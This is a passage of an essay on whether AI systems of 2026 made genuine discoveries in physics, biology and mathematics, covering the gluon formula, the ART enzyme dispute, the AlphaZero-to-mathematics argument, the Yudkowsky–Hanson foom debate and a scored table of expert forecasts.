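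This result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, which are far larger and can reason at length before they answer, whereas the tested models had to answer at once. The experiment is more useful as a warning about leakage, because just 64 examples, 0.64% of the training data, turned complete failure into moderate success. A few stray pages about relativity in the training data could likewise help a model pass Hassabis's test.

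### The gluon formula

A February 2026 claim of AI discovery in physics concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. For each possible outcome of a gluon collision, physicists calculate an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size gives the probability of that outcome. The standard method adds up diagrams, one for each way the gluons can join and split. Even the simplest approximation, called tree level, requires 4 diagrams for four gluons, 220 for six and more than ten million for ten.

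A gluon can spin in one of two ways relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. Physicists had generally assumed that the tree-level amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus. Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger found that the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions quickly became very complicated.

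OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons, valid in one region of the possible momenta. An internal OpenAI model then ran for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and produced a proof. The physicists checked the formula by hand with a standard method that builds each amplitude from those with fewer gluons. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly as the energy of one gluon shrinks to zero. Their preprint, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, lists Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author, and Lupsasca also works there.

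The summer's mathematical results answered questions that people had already posed. Here the AI proposed a new statement, and it was correct, so the formula meets part of Tao's description. But people discovered the part that specialists had not expected, which is that the amplitudes are nonzero. Physicists had found simple formulas behind masses of diagrams before. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-line formula for amplitudes with two minus gluons, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed said of the new result that he had long thought computers might be able to find such formulas.

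The formula also does not link two fields, and it avoids the difficulty of testing a claim against nature, which separates science from mathematics. The special alignment is impossible for real gluons in ordinary spacetime. It requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no collider can test the formula directly. Because the formula is a theorem about an accepted theory, a proof is enough to establish it, but for the same reason it provides no new evidence that the theory describes nature.

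### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's claim of 23 September is about nature. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. The bacterium keeps short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, copies them into RNA and uses the copies to guide an enzyme that cuts matching DNA. Biologists turned this into a tool for editing genes.

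Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look in public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for detailed reports. The search used about 210 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per enzyme, so the agents can't have looked closely at most of them.

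One AI agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase while reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier reports. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, calls the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Each has a partner gene and an array of repeating units about 200 DNA letters long. In laboratory experiments, Anthropic's scientists found that during infection the virus copies the array into RNA, which appears as separate pieces.

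Biologists already knew the enzyme, but the array, the partner gene and the recognition that the three belong together were new. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, called the arrays "genuinely intriguing", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. His group had earlier found another family of CRISPR-like arrays, called TIGR, also mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. According to the McGovern Institute, that search used a language model trained on proteins to sort the finds into groups. A Stanford team independently described a system comparable to but distinct from ART, as Amodei acknowledged in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Specialists were therefore already looking for arrays of this kind, and the surprise was that this enzyme had one.

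Even that discovery did not surprise at least one group. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The group says it had studied the system for four years. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that the discovery was not Claude's own.

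Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which the agent inspects the DNA and remarks on the repeats, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how the agent noticed the array during the search, but it can't rule out that training on related material had made the model more likely to flag such an array as interesting. A stronger check would be to look for the group's conversations in the training data, or to repeat the search with a model trained before those conversations began.

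This dispute, like the one over Navier–Stokes, is about credit. If the Copenhagen group is right about its own work, the array is more likely to be real, because people had found it by other means. But if the group's findings reached Claude, the two discoveries don't count as independent, and ART becomes much weaker evidence of what an AI can discover unaided. Swanson could show which published papers he had combined to connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease, but nobody outside Anthropic can trace what Claude had read in the same way.

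### Evidence as strong as a checked proof

Even without the dispute, nobody knows what ART does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", but called the finding preliminary. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. So far the resemblance to CRISPR is only a promising analogy, and biologists would have to deliberately alter the system to establish a link.

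Suppose each piece of RNA guides the enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Biologists could rewrite one unit of the array to match a new site 20 letters long, predict that the enzyme will act on that site, and test the prediction. DNA has four letters, so a random 20-letter sequence would match a given site with a probability of 1 in 4²⁰, about one in a trillion. A correct prediction would therefore provide about 40 bits of evidence against coincidence. The McGovern Institute reports that Zhang's group found RNA guides in the TIGR arrays, so biologists could obtain this kind of evidence.

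Even if the result were not a coincidence, it could come from a contaminated sample, which could give the same result every time. The biologists would also have to disable the enzyme and the partner gene separately to see whether the effect disappears, and another laboratory would have to repeat the work with its own materials. If all of this succeeded in several viruses, doubting that the array guides the enzyme would be about as hard as doubting a theorem that Lean has checked.

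The explanation for such a discovery could still change, even after passing many tests. Newton's theory of gravity connected falling objects on Earth with the motion of the planets, and it passed almost every test for two centuries. But Mercury's orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century, and Newton's law attributes only 532 of them to the pull of the other planets. General relativity, in which gravity isn't a force, explains the remaining 43. Engineers still use Newton's law to send spacecraft to Mercury.

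## The argument from Go to mathematics, premise by premise

Fridman's comparison with AlphaZero implies an argument that neither he nor Tao spelled out. In about two years, computer Go went from amateur strength to far beyond the best professionals, largely through self-play, so self-play might do the same for mathematics. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. AlphaZero surpassed human players because it learned from its own experience.
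2. Mathematics also provides a reliable result to learn from, because a proof checker can tell whether a proof is correct.
3. A system can set itself problems of the right difficulty, so it never runs out of useful practice.
4. This practice teaches the system which proof strategies are promising, as AlphaZero learned which positions were good.
5. A system that finds moves nobody expected will also find statements nobody expected.

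If all five are true, we should expect a sudden advance in mathematics that surprises the experts.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, comes closest to holding the whole argument. Its main source is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI will become superhuman mainly by learning from experience, and they give mathematics as an early example, but they don't discuss conjectures. The premise about judgement comes from Tao's conversation with Fridman. The premise about unexpected statements is close to Silver's hope that AI will "discover new things that humans don't know", which Kahn (2026) quotes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Kahn reports that Silver left Google DeepMind to found a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised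 $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, sum up its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

### Does experience have to replace human knowledge?

Silver and Sutton think a system that only imitates people is unlikely to surpass them, and that the supply of useful human text is running out. They also object to training a system on people's ratings of its answers, because it then can't discover a strategy that the raters don't appreciate. Kahn applies this objection to move 37, saying that raters might have given it a thumbs-down and that training would then have made such moves rarer.

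Something similar happened in the knot project. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that Marc Lackenby, one of the Oxford mathematicians, said the false first version of the conjecture was missing a quantity. The AI had already detected it, but the team "had just ignored it as a bit of noise".

Silver and Sutton would replace ratings with *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the environment, such as the measured strength of a new material. They imagine that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of God. The system could get past that reasoning only by testing its ideas against the world.

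AlphaGo, which played move 37 and beat Lee Sedol, first learned from human games. A system can therefore surprise experts without discarding what they know. Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing systems "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Researchers largely turned to language models because human text covered many more tasks.

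Silver and Sutton reply that a system can start from human data and then go far beyond it. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more. This supports a weak form of the premise, that experience can take a system further than its human examples. Silver's company is betting on a much stronger form, that a system doesn't need human examples.

### A reward for truth, and none for interest

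Lean provides a nearly ideal grounded reward, and it checks proofs quickly. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI learning from the physical world can learn no faster than experiments can be run, which they think may slow AI's progress. A new drug, for example, still needs trials. An AI that proves theorems in Lean doesn't have to wait for experiments, so if learning from experience can produce sudden progress anywhere outside games, mathematics is a likely place.

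Passing Lean's check is a much weaker measure of success than winning a game of Go, though. Winning is the whole purpose of playing Go, but a proof that passes may establish something nobody wants proved, such as the last six digits of 3^100. Lean also can't check a conjecture this way, because a conjecture has no proof yet.

Silver and Sutton suggest handling vague goals with a neural network that combines several measured signals into one reward and adjusts the mix when users say how satisfied they are. For someone who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. One could extend this to conjectures with a reward that combines numerical support, brevity and the number of other results that depend on the statement, which mathematicians would occasionally correct.

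This brings back human judgement and some of the limits it imposes, which Silver and Sutton wanted to remove. They reply that people would judge consequences instead of proposals, just as someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. But the consequences of a conjecture can take decades to appear, as Taniyama's did. Progress on conjectures could therefore be slow for the same reason as progress on drugs, even if proofs come quickly.

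### Practice without an opponent

Mathematics has no opponent to keep the practice hard enough, but a conjecturer such as STP's can do part of the same job.

Silver and Sutton argue that the data a system learns from must keep improving as the system does, because a capable system will soon outgrow any "static procedure" for generating data. AlphaProof only partly meets this standard. It gained new experience by generating proofs, but most of the problems it worked on came from a fixed set written by people.

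An opponent also keeps a Go program's practice relevant, because any weakness the opponent exploits is a weakness at Go. In mathematics, a conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can lead the prover into long, pointless statements, as Minimo's did. Existing systems show that a program can control how hard its practice is, but they provide much less evidence that it can choose a worthwhile direction.

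### Tao's "sense of smell"

Programmers use the term "code smell" for signs that code is bad, which they can notice before they find the fault. When Lex Fridman mentioned this on his podcast, Tao said that mathematicians have a similar sense for proofs. He thought AlphaZero had developed such a sense for Go and chess. It can't explain why a position is good for White, but it can use that judgement to plan.

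In mathematics, such a sense would help a system decide how to break up a problem. Tao imagined an AI that proposes splitting a task into two smaller ones and can tell whether both look easier than the original and have a good chance of being true. Most splits don't meet these conditions, because a random change to a problem tends to make it harder.

Suppose a prover has a 30% chance of proving a theorem directly. It could split the theorem into two parts that it has a 90% and an 80% chance of proving. If the two chances are independent, it proves both parts 72% of the time, so the split is worth making. Another split, into parts with chances of 50% and 40%, would succeed only 20% of the time. A good value estimate would let the prover choose the first split before it had worked on any of the parts. (These numbers are illustrative.)

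#### Too many possible steps

This judgement matters more because mathematics has no fixed list of moves. Live Science points out that Go is very large but finite, whereas mathematical problems have no limit. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the paper on AlphaProof, refers to the "boundless concepts" of mathematics.

Good judgement can make a very large search manageable. In practice, a prover considers only the steps its network suggests. If it considers six at each of 20 steps, there are 6^20 possible sequences, about 4 × 10^15. If it can recognise four of every six as hopeless, only 2^20 remain, about a million.

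A prover can't try a step that its network never suggests. A Go program can list every legal move, so AlphaGo's search could reach a move to which its network had given a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a useful tactic has that probability, a prover that samples six tactics has only a 0.06% chance of generating it, and would need about 6,900 samples for an even chance. A prover may therefore be less likely than a Go program to find a surprising step like move 37.

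#### No record of failed attempts

In June 2025 Tao said it wasn't clear how to give an AI this sense of smell. He thought the systems of the time struggled most to recognize when they had taken a wrong turn. He also said that AlphaProof's approach didn't scale, since it took three days of Google's computing to solve one school-level problem, and harder problems would take exponentially more.

The lack of a record of mathematics' "negative space", the proposals that people tried and dropped, could explain part of this difficulty. But AlphaGo Zero had no record of people's bad moves either, and it learned from its own defeats. A prover can likewise learn from failed searches, as Minimo did, though it learns less from a failed search than a Go program does from a lost game. A program can also generate the mistakes and repairs that Tao said were missing, as PatternMiner did when it used counterexamples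 to revise its statements. A mathematician's abandoned notes would also contain true statements that the mathematician dropped because they were dull.

The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* adds that AlphaZero combines its judgement with a tree search. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without the search, so even excellent judgement might not be enough for a hard proof unless the system also explores where each step leads.

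### A new move and a new game

In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the match against Lee, Hassabis (2026) called move 37 a glimpse of AI's ability to think outside the box. But he wrote that true invention would require a system that could create a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He made nearly the same distinction about mathematics in an interview published by CMSWire, saying that the highest human creativity includes "coming up with a breakthrough conjecture" as well as solving one.

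The rest of the game showed that move 37 was good. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won. There is no such test of whether a newly invented game is good. A program could measure part of a game's depth by counting levels of skill, where players at each level beat those one level down 75% of the time. But a designer might raise that count just by adding complicated rules, and nobody has a formula for measuring how elegant a game is.

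Two of Hassabis's examples show the same difference. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices. A program can count the steps a method takes, so AlphaEvolve could check whether a new method was an improvement, much as a Go program can check whether it has won. Google's AI co-scientist, by contrast, proposed a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance. The evidence that this hypothesis was good comes from researchers at Imperial College London, who had spent years developing and testing the same idea.

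Still, the skills of proving theorems and proposing statements overlap. When a prover splits a problem in two, as in Tao's example, it proposes two small conjectures, and it is more likely to succeed if they are true and useful. A lemma that connects two fields could first appear this way and later matter more than the theorem it was meant to help prove. This is the best reason to think that skill at proving might lead to the milestone. Its weakness is that the system judges each statement by how much it helps with one problem, usually chosen by a person, whereas McKay's remark about the Monster and the j-function wasn't a step towards proving anything.

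### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, people were arguing about what self-play meant for other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether AI might "foom", meaning that one system's abilities grow so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected slower, more widely shared progress, because he thought AI would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies.

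In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, yet it played better than they did. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and it came from a single laboratory. In two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that further matches seemed pointless. Yudkowsky had expected rapid gains mainly from AI that improves itself, but these gains came without any self-improvement. He admitted that he too would have lost money betting against such speed.

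Yudkowsky also conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. Hanson's side could still argue that the real world contains many facts that took people centuries to gather and that an AI couldn't learn quickly. Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outdo everyone else across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy. Computer science had long had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another of these. Programmers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, so he didn't think one more was much evidence about whether a few would ever be enough. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates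 of progress.

The evidence available in 2017 favoured Hanson. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn one game without human knowledge, which is weak evidence about a whole economy. But his defence is weaker in mathematics, because a system can check a proof without gathering facts about the world. If abrupt progress is possible in any serious subject, we should expect it in mathematics.

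A later assessment, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, finds that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, the project Douglas Lenat began after writing AM to record common-sense knowledge by hand. Modern AI systems don't need to import anything from Cyc. The mathematics of 2026 also favours Yudkowsky on one point, since the famous results came from general models rather than assemblies of parts built for each field. But those models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge would suggest, and no laboratory was far ahead of the others. OpenAI and Alpöge, who used Claude, were working on closely related fluid problems at the same time.

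### Was 2026 abrupt, and did it come by this route?

In late 2025 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that mathematics hadn't yet had a moment like Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. No computer had proved a theorem that no person could prove. In 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months after the unit distance result. In calendar time, this was at least as abrupt as the progress in Go, where two years passed between AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and AlphaGo Zero.

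The underlying ability may have grown more evenly than this suggests. Buzzard described chess programs as getting good, then better and better, until one beat the best human. Steady improvement can look like a leap when a program overtakes the best human. In mathematics, AI systems also rose from a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad to gold in 2025, when Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Some of the speed of progress in 2026 also came from heavy spending on computing, as it had with AlphaGo.

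The 2026 results seem to have come by a quite different route from the one in the argument. AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules of Go, while the 2026 models began with much of what mathematicians had written. People also chose the famous problems. Reinforcement learning may well have been essential, and Hassabis says that Deep Think's gold medal came from "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", but it is still unclear how much self-play contributed to the 2026 results. They are compatible with the modest premise that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, though they don't support the bolder premise that it should do without those examples. Silver's company may eventually test the bolder premise, but in September 2026 Fortune was still reporting on its hiring.

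A prediction Tao gave Live Science in 2025 describes the year better than the comparison with Go does. He expected AI to sweep through the literature within a few years and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them famous. OpenAI's several hundred results in October look much like the start of this. Such a sweep needs capable provers and a long list of open questions, which mathematicians had already written, but not a system that can think of new ones.

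There is some evidence that AI systems have learned to judge which approaches to a problem are promising. The model that settled the unit distance problem tried to disprove the conjecture, although most experts believed it was true, and chose to use number fields. This was a much better choice of strategy than Tao thought AI could make a year earlier, though a single success doesn't show how often the model chooses badly.

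The argument has the least support in its step from unexpected moves to unexpected statements. Using number fields on a problem about points in the plane was an unexpected move, and according to Alpöge, so was Claude's chain of √X lifts. The gluon formula was a new statement, but people contributed the surprising part of that discovery.

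## What forecasters expected and what happened

Most people who gave a date or probability for the results of 2026 expected them much later, if at all. Apart from Tao's answer to Fridman, the recorded forecasts are about contests and famous problems, where it is easier to tell whether the event happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the most careful forecasts. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts separately estimated when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has over 330 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, and 60 superforecasters. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered LEAP's question about the Millennium problems.

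Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, which publishes the median. Its strictest question on this subject is *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024). *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), written by a user of the site, asks for a probability instead of a date.

Other forecasts come from individuals. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt gave several around the end of 2025 in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The founders of Harmonic, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, gave theirs in a 2024 conversation excerpted in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Tao made his forecast for 2026 in a 2023 essay for Microsoft, *Embracing change and resetting expectations*. Zvi quotes Tao's later guess about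 the Riemann hypothesis and records a bet and the Metaculus medians from just before the proof.

| Made | Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (median date 2035) | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% (median date 2030) | Happened in July 2025 |
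| 2023 | Tao | AI of 2026, properly used, will be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research | No probability | Broadly right |
| Sept 2024 | Tenev and Achim | People and AI together may solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029 | No probability | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |
| Dec 2024 | Matt Schwartz (for), Litt (against) | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Even odds | Schwartz won $200 |
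| Early 2025 | Hassabis | Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem | Mid-2026 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| March 2025 | Litt, in a bet with Tamay Besiroglu | By early 2030, AI can regularly produce papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* on its own, for about $100,000 each | 25% | Open |
| June 2025 | Tao | When somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis | "So far out of reach"; "no clue" on the date | Proved 17 months later |
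| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute panel (LEAP) | AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem | By 2030: experts 20.4%, superforecasters 20.5%. By 2040: 60% | Open |
| Around the end of 2025 | Litt | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | 15% | Proved within about a year |
| Around the end of 2025 | Litt | Number of Millennium problems AI will solve autonomously within ten years | Zero | Disputed |
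| Nov 2025, July 2026, Nov 2026 | Metaculus users | Date of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis | Dec 2059, then the 2040s, then 2035 | Proved in November 2026 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus users | An AI "operating independently" solves a Millennium problem and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median Dec 2035 | Open |
| 2026 | Superforecasters interviewed by the institute | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% | Depends on what "solved" means |
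| Oct 2026 | Tao | When somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis | "Maybe 2050" | Proved 35 days later |

### How large the surprises were

The Olympiad gold carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts, which means the experts had thought it nearly four times as likely. Neither group came close to expecting it, but the superforecasters, who had good general forecasting records, did worse here than the experts, who knew the subject.

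Litt's 15% for the Riemann hypothesis covered ten years, so a proof at some point in that period would have carried 2.7 bits of surprise for him. If he had thought a proof equally likely in every year, he would have given the first year about 1.6%, and a proof in that year would have carried 6 bits. More than half of those 6 bits would have come from how early the proof arrived.

Tao gave no probability in October, but we can treat "maybe 2050" as a median. An even chance of a proof within 24 years, with the same chance each year, implies a 2.8% chance in the next 12 months and about 0.3% in the next 35 days. A proof would carry 5.1 bits of surprise on the yearly figure and 8.5 on the shorter one. Someone whose median is 2050 can therefore still believe that a proof next year is quite possible, which is easy to miss if only the date is quoted.

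### What it takes for a question to resolve

Mayland began with the written terms used to *resolve* the forecasting question, or declare its answer. LEAP counts a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A yes by the end of 2027 would have required a solution published by the end of 2025, so Mayland gave it only a 2% chance.

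Mayland will be right, even though a person working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Mayland's 2% should score 0.0004. If LEAP had asked only for a computer-checked proof, the same 2% would score 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1.

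The 2030 question is harder to judge. A solution published by the end of 2028 could qualify just in time, but Clay took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem solved before 2026. At that pace, a proof published in 2027 wouldn't count until 2034. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and suggested that the details of Clay's rules might explain why the others were lower. The panel's 20% may therefore partly reflect how long they expected Clay to take to accept a proof.

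The same doubt applies to the superforecasters' 10% for the end of 2026, because Understanding AI doesn't say what counted as solved. Under Clay's rules, a solution couldn't have qualified by then, so 10% would have been far too high. Most of the superforecasters presumably used a looser standard, such as a proof that experts believe. By that standard, the event they were forecasting happened, and 10% was too low.

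Forecasting questions also differ in how much human help they allow. LEAP accepts substantial assistance from AI if five experts agree that the AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis might well pass, although the experts would have to judge what people could have done without AI. If Masullo's draft turned out to be correct, it would show that a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, but not that a person would have found Claude's part of Alpöge's argument.

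The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not meet the strict Metaculus question's criteria, because Alpöge chose the direction and the AI was therefore not operating independently. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a closer case, since its agents proposed the solution, but people chose the problem and passed findings between groups. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that the announcement on 8 September started a debate about what the humans and the machines each contributed. No peer-reviewed journal has published the result yet, so the Metaculus question would remain open even if everyone agreed that the agents had worked alone.

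The same difficulty applies to Litt's forecast that AI would not autonomously solve any Millennium problem within ten years, because it depends on what "autonomously" means. OpenAI may have proved him wrong in less than a year if the word allows people to set the problem and supply the computers. But rumours prompted OpenAI's effort, and they count against calling it autonomous if the word also rules out hints.

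In November 2025, Metaculus users gave very different dates for three similar-sounding questions. Their median was September 2031 for the next solution of any Millennium problem, June 2035 for a published solution by an independent AI, and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Different people answered each question, and the questions had only 61, 20 and 21 forecasters respectively, so the gaps don't come from the wording alone. Still, anyone quoting a single "Metaculus date" for AI and the great problems could have chosen dates as much as 28 years apart.

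isinlor's question had far more forecasters, 230, who gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium problem. The outcome may now depend on which proof Clay accepts first. OpenAI's agents found one, and people working with AI found the others.

### Do experts always guess too late?

Most forecasters were too cautious about the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis. Even Tenev and Achim, whose company was building a mathematical AI, were three years too cautious about the Riemann hypothesis.

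Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or medium-difficulty Olympiad problems. When he asked models for ideas on a deep problem, the answers were almost always nonsense. He thought their main weakness was long tasks, and that a model able to do six months of software engineering might also do good research, but he didn't think it would necessarily solve the Millennium problems.

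The evidence was still mixed in April 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Tao said that models were good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". A month later an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, which was not an easy problem of that kind.

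Several forecasts were close, however. Hassabis's year and a half ended in the middle of 2026, about two months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He had been speaking of his own company, not OpenAI, but he was nearly right about the date. The biggest factor in Mayland's forecast was how seriously to take Hassabis. Mayland could have started from the historical rate instead. The seven Millennium problems had been open for about 100 years on average, and mathematicians had solved one of them, or one per 700 problem-years. At that rate, the chance of a solution to any of the remaining six within five years is about 4%. Mayland's 40% was ten times as high, and even the panel, at 20%, assumed that AI would make a large difference.

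Mayland was not always more optimistic about AI than the experts. On LEAP's question about driverless taxis in the United States, he expected them to provide 2.2% of ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought that local regulation and city-by-city expansion would slow their growth. The figures for 2027 will show which forecast was closer.

Litt was also right about some of the mathematics, which his 15% estimate doesn't show. He told Epoch AI that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should resemble André Weil's proof for curves over finite number systems, and that the difficulty was to make its steps work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude adapted Stepanov's later method for the same case, and much of their work went into that difficulty. Tao said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025 that opinion had drifted towards believing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes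 equations can blow up, and the 2026 results pointed the same way.

#### Tao's own record

Tao's 2023 forecast was also good, though its wording leaves room for argument. In March, AI Beat's *The 2026 prediction* (2026) judged that AI was trustworthy for finding known results and for small tasks with easily checked answers, which is less than most people expect of a co-author. Tao was more positive that month. Nicholson's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026) reports that he had compared an OpenAI model in September 2024 to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", but now called current models "ready for primetime". OpenAI hosts that article, so its choice of quotations may be flattering. Even so, the events of May and afterwards make AI Beat's verdict look too harsh, because a model that can settle the unit distance conjecture has done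 more than many human co-authors do.

Tao has usually avoided giving dates. When Fridman asked him about the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, he said that a breakthrough in another area of mathematics would probably have to come first. When Patel asked him in March 2026 when autonomous AI would produce most mathematical progress, he declined to name a year and said that further breakthroughs were needed, according to Hvylya's *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says*.

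Tao's October guess is his clearest miss, but three sources report it differently. Zvi quotes him as saying "maybe 2050", Understanding AI says he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and The New Indian Express reports that he expected no solution before 2050. The last version is much the strongest, because it leaves almost no chance of an earlier proof. Someone who said "maybe 2050" could have seen a fair chance of a proof in the next few years.

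In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from the same month, Tao (2026) correctly observed that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". This was a sensible starting point for a forecast about an ordinary frontier problem, but a poorer guide to the Riemann hypothesis, because AI companies had a strong reason to concentrate on it, as Tao suspected. OpenAI had also released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis ten days before his guess.

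#### Forecasts that came too early

In the best-known early forecast for AI mathematics, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four colour theorem, but people had planned the proof, and the theorem had been conjectured more than a century earlier. Simon and Newell's forecast was therefore decades too early. They also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat the reigning champion until 1997.

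Mathematicians had made a similar mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. Litt says that when Weil proved his version in the 1940s, people expected a proof of the full hypothesis to follow soon, but about eighty years passed without one.

Experts don't always guess too late, but the record shows that from about 2022 onwards, most of them expected AI to take longer than it did to solve hard problems that people had already posed.

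Even that conclusion needs some caution, because quoted forecasts are not a fair sample. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, about ten will happen, and a critic who collects only those ten will find ten forecasts that look much too low. The ninety events that didn't happen seldom make the news. The date of the assessment adds another bias. By December 2026 we can already tell that a forecast of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was too late, but we can't yet show that a forecast that AI will settle some other problem by 2028 was too early.

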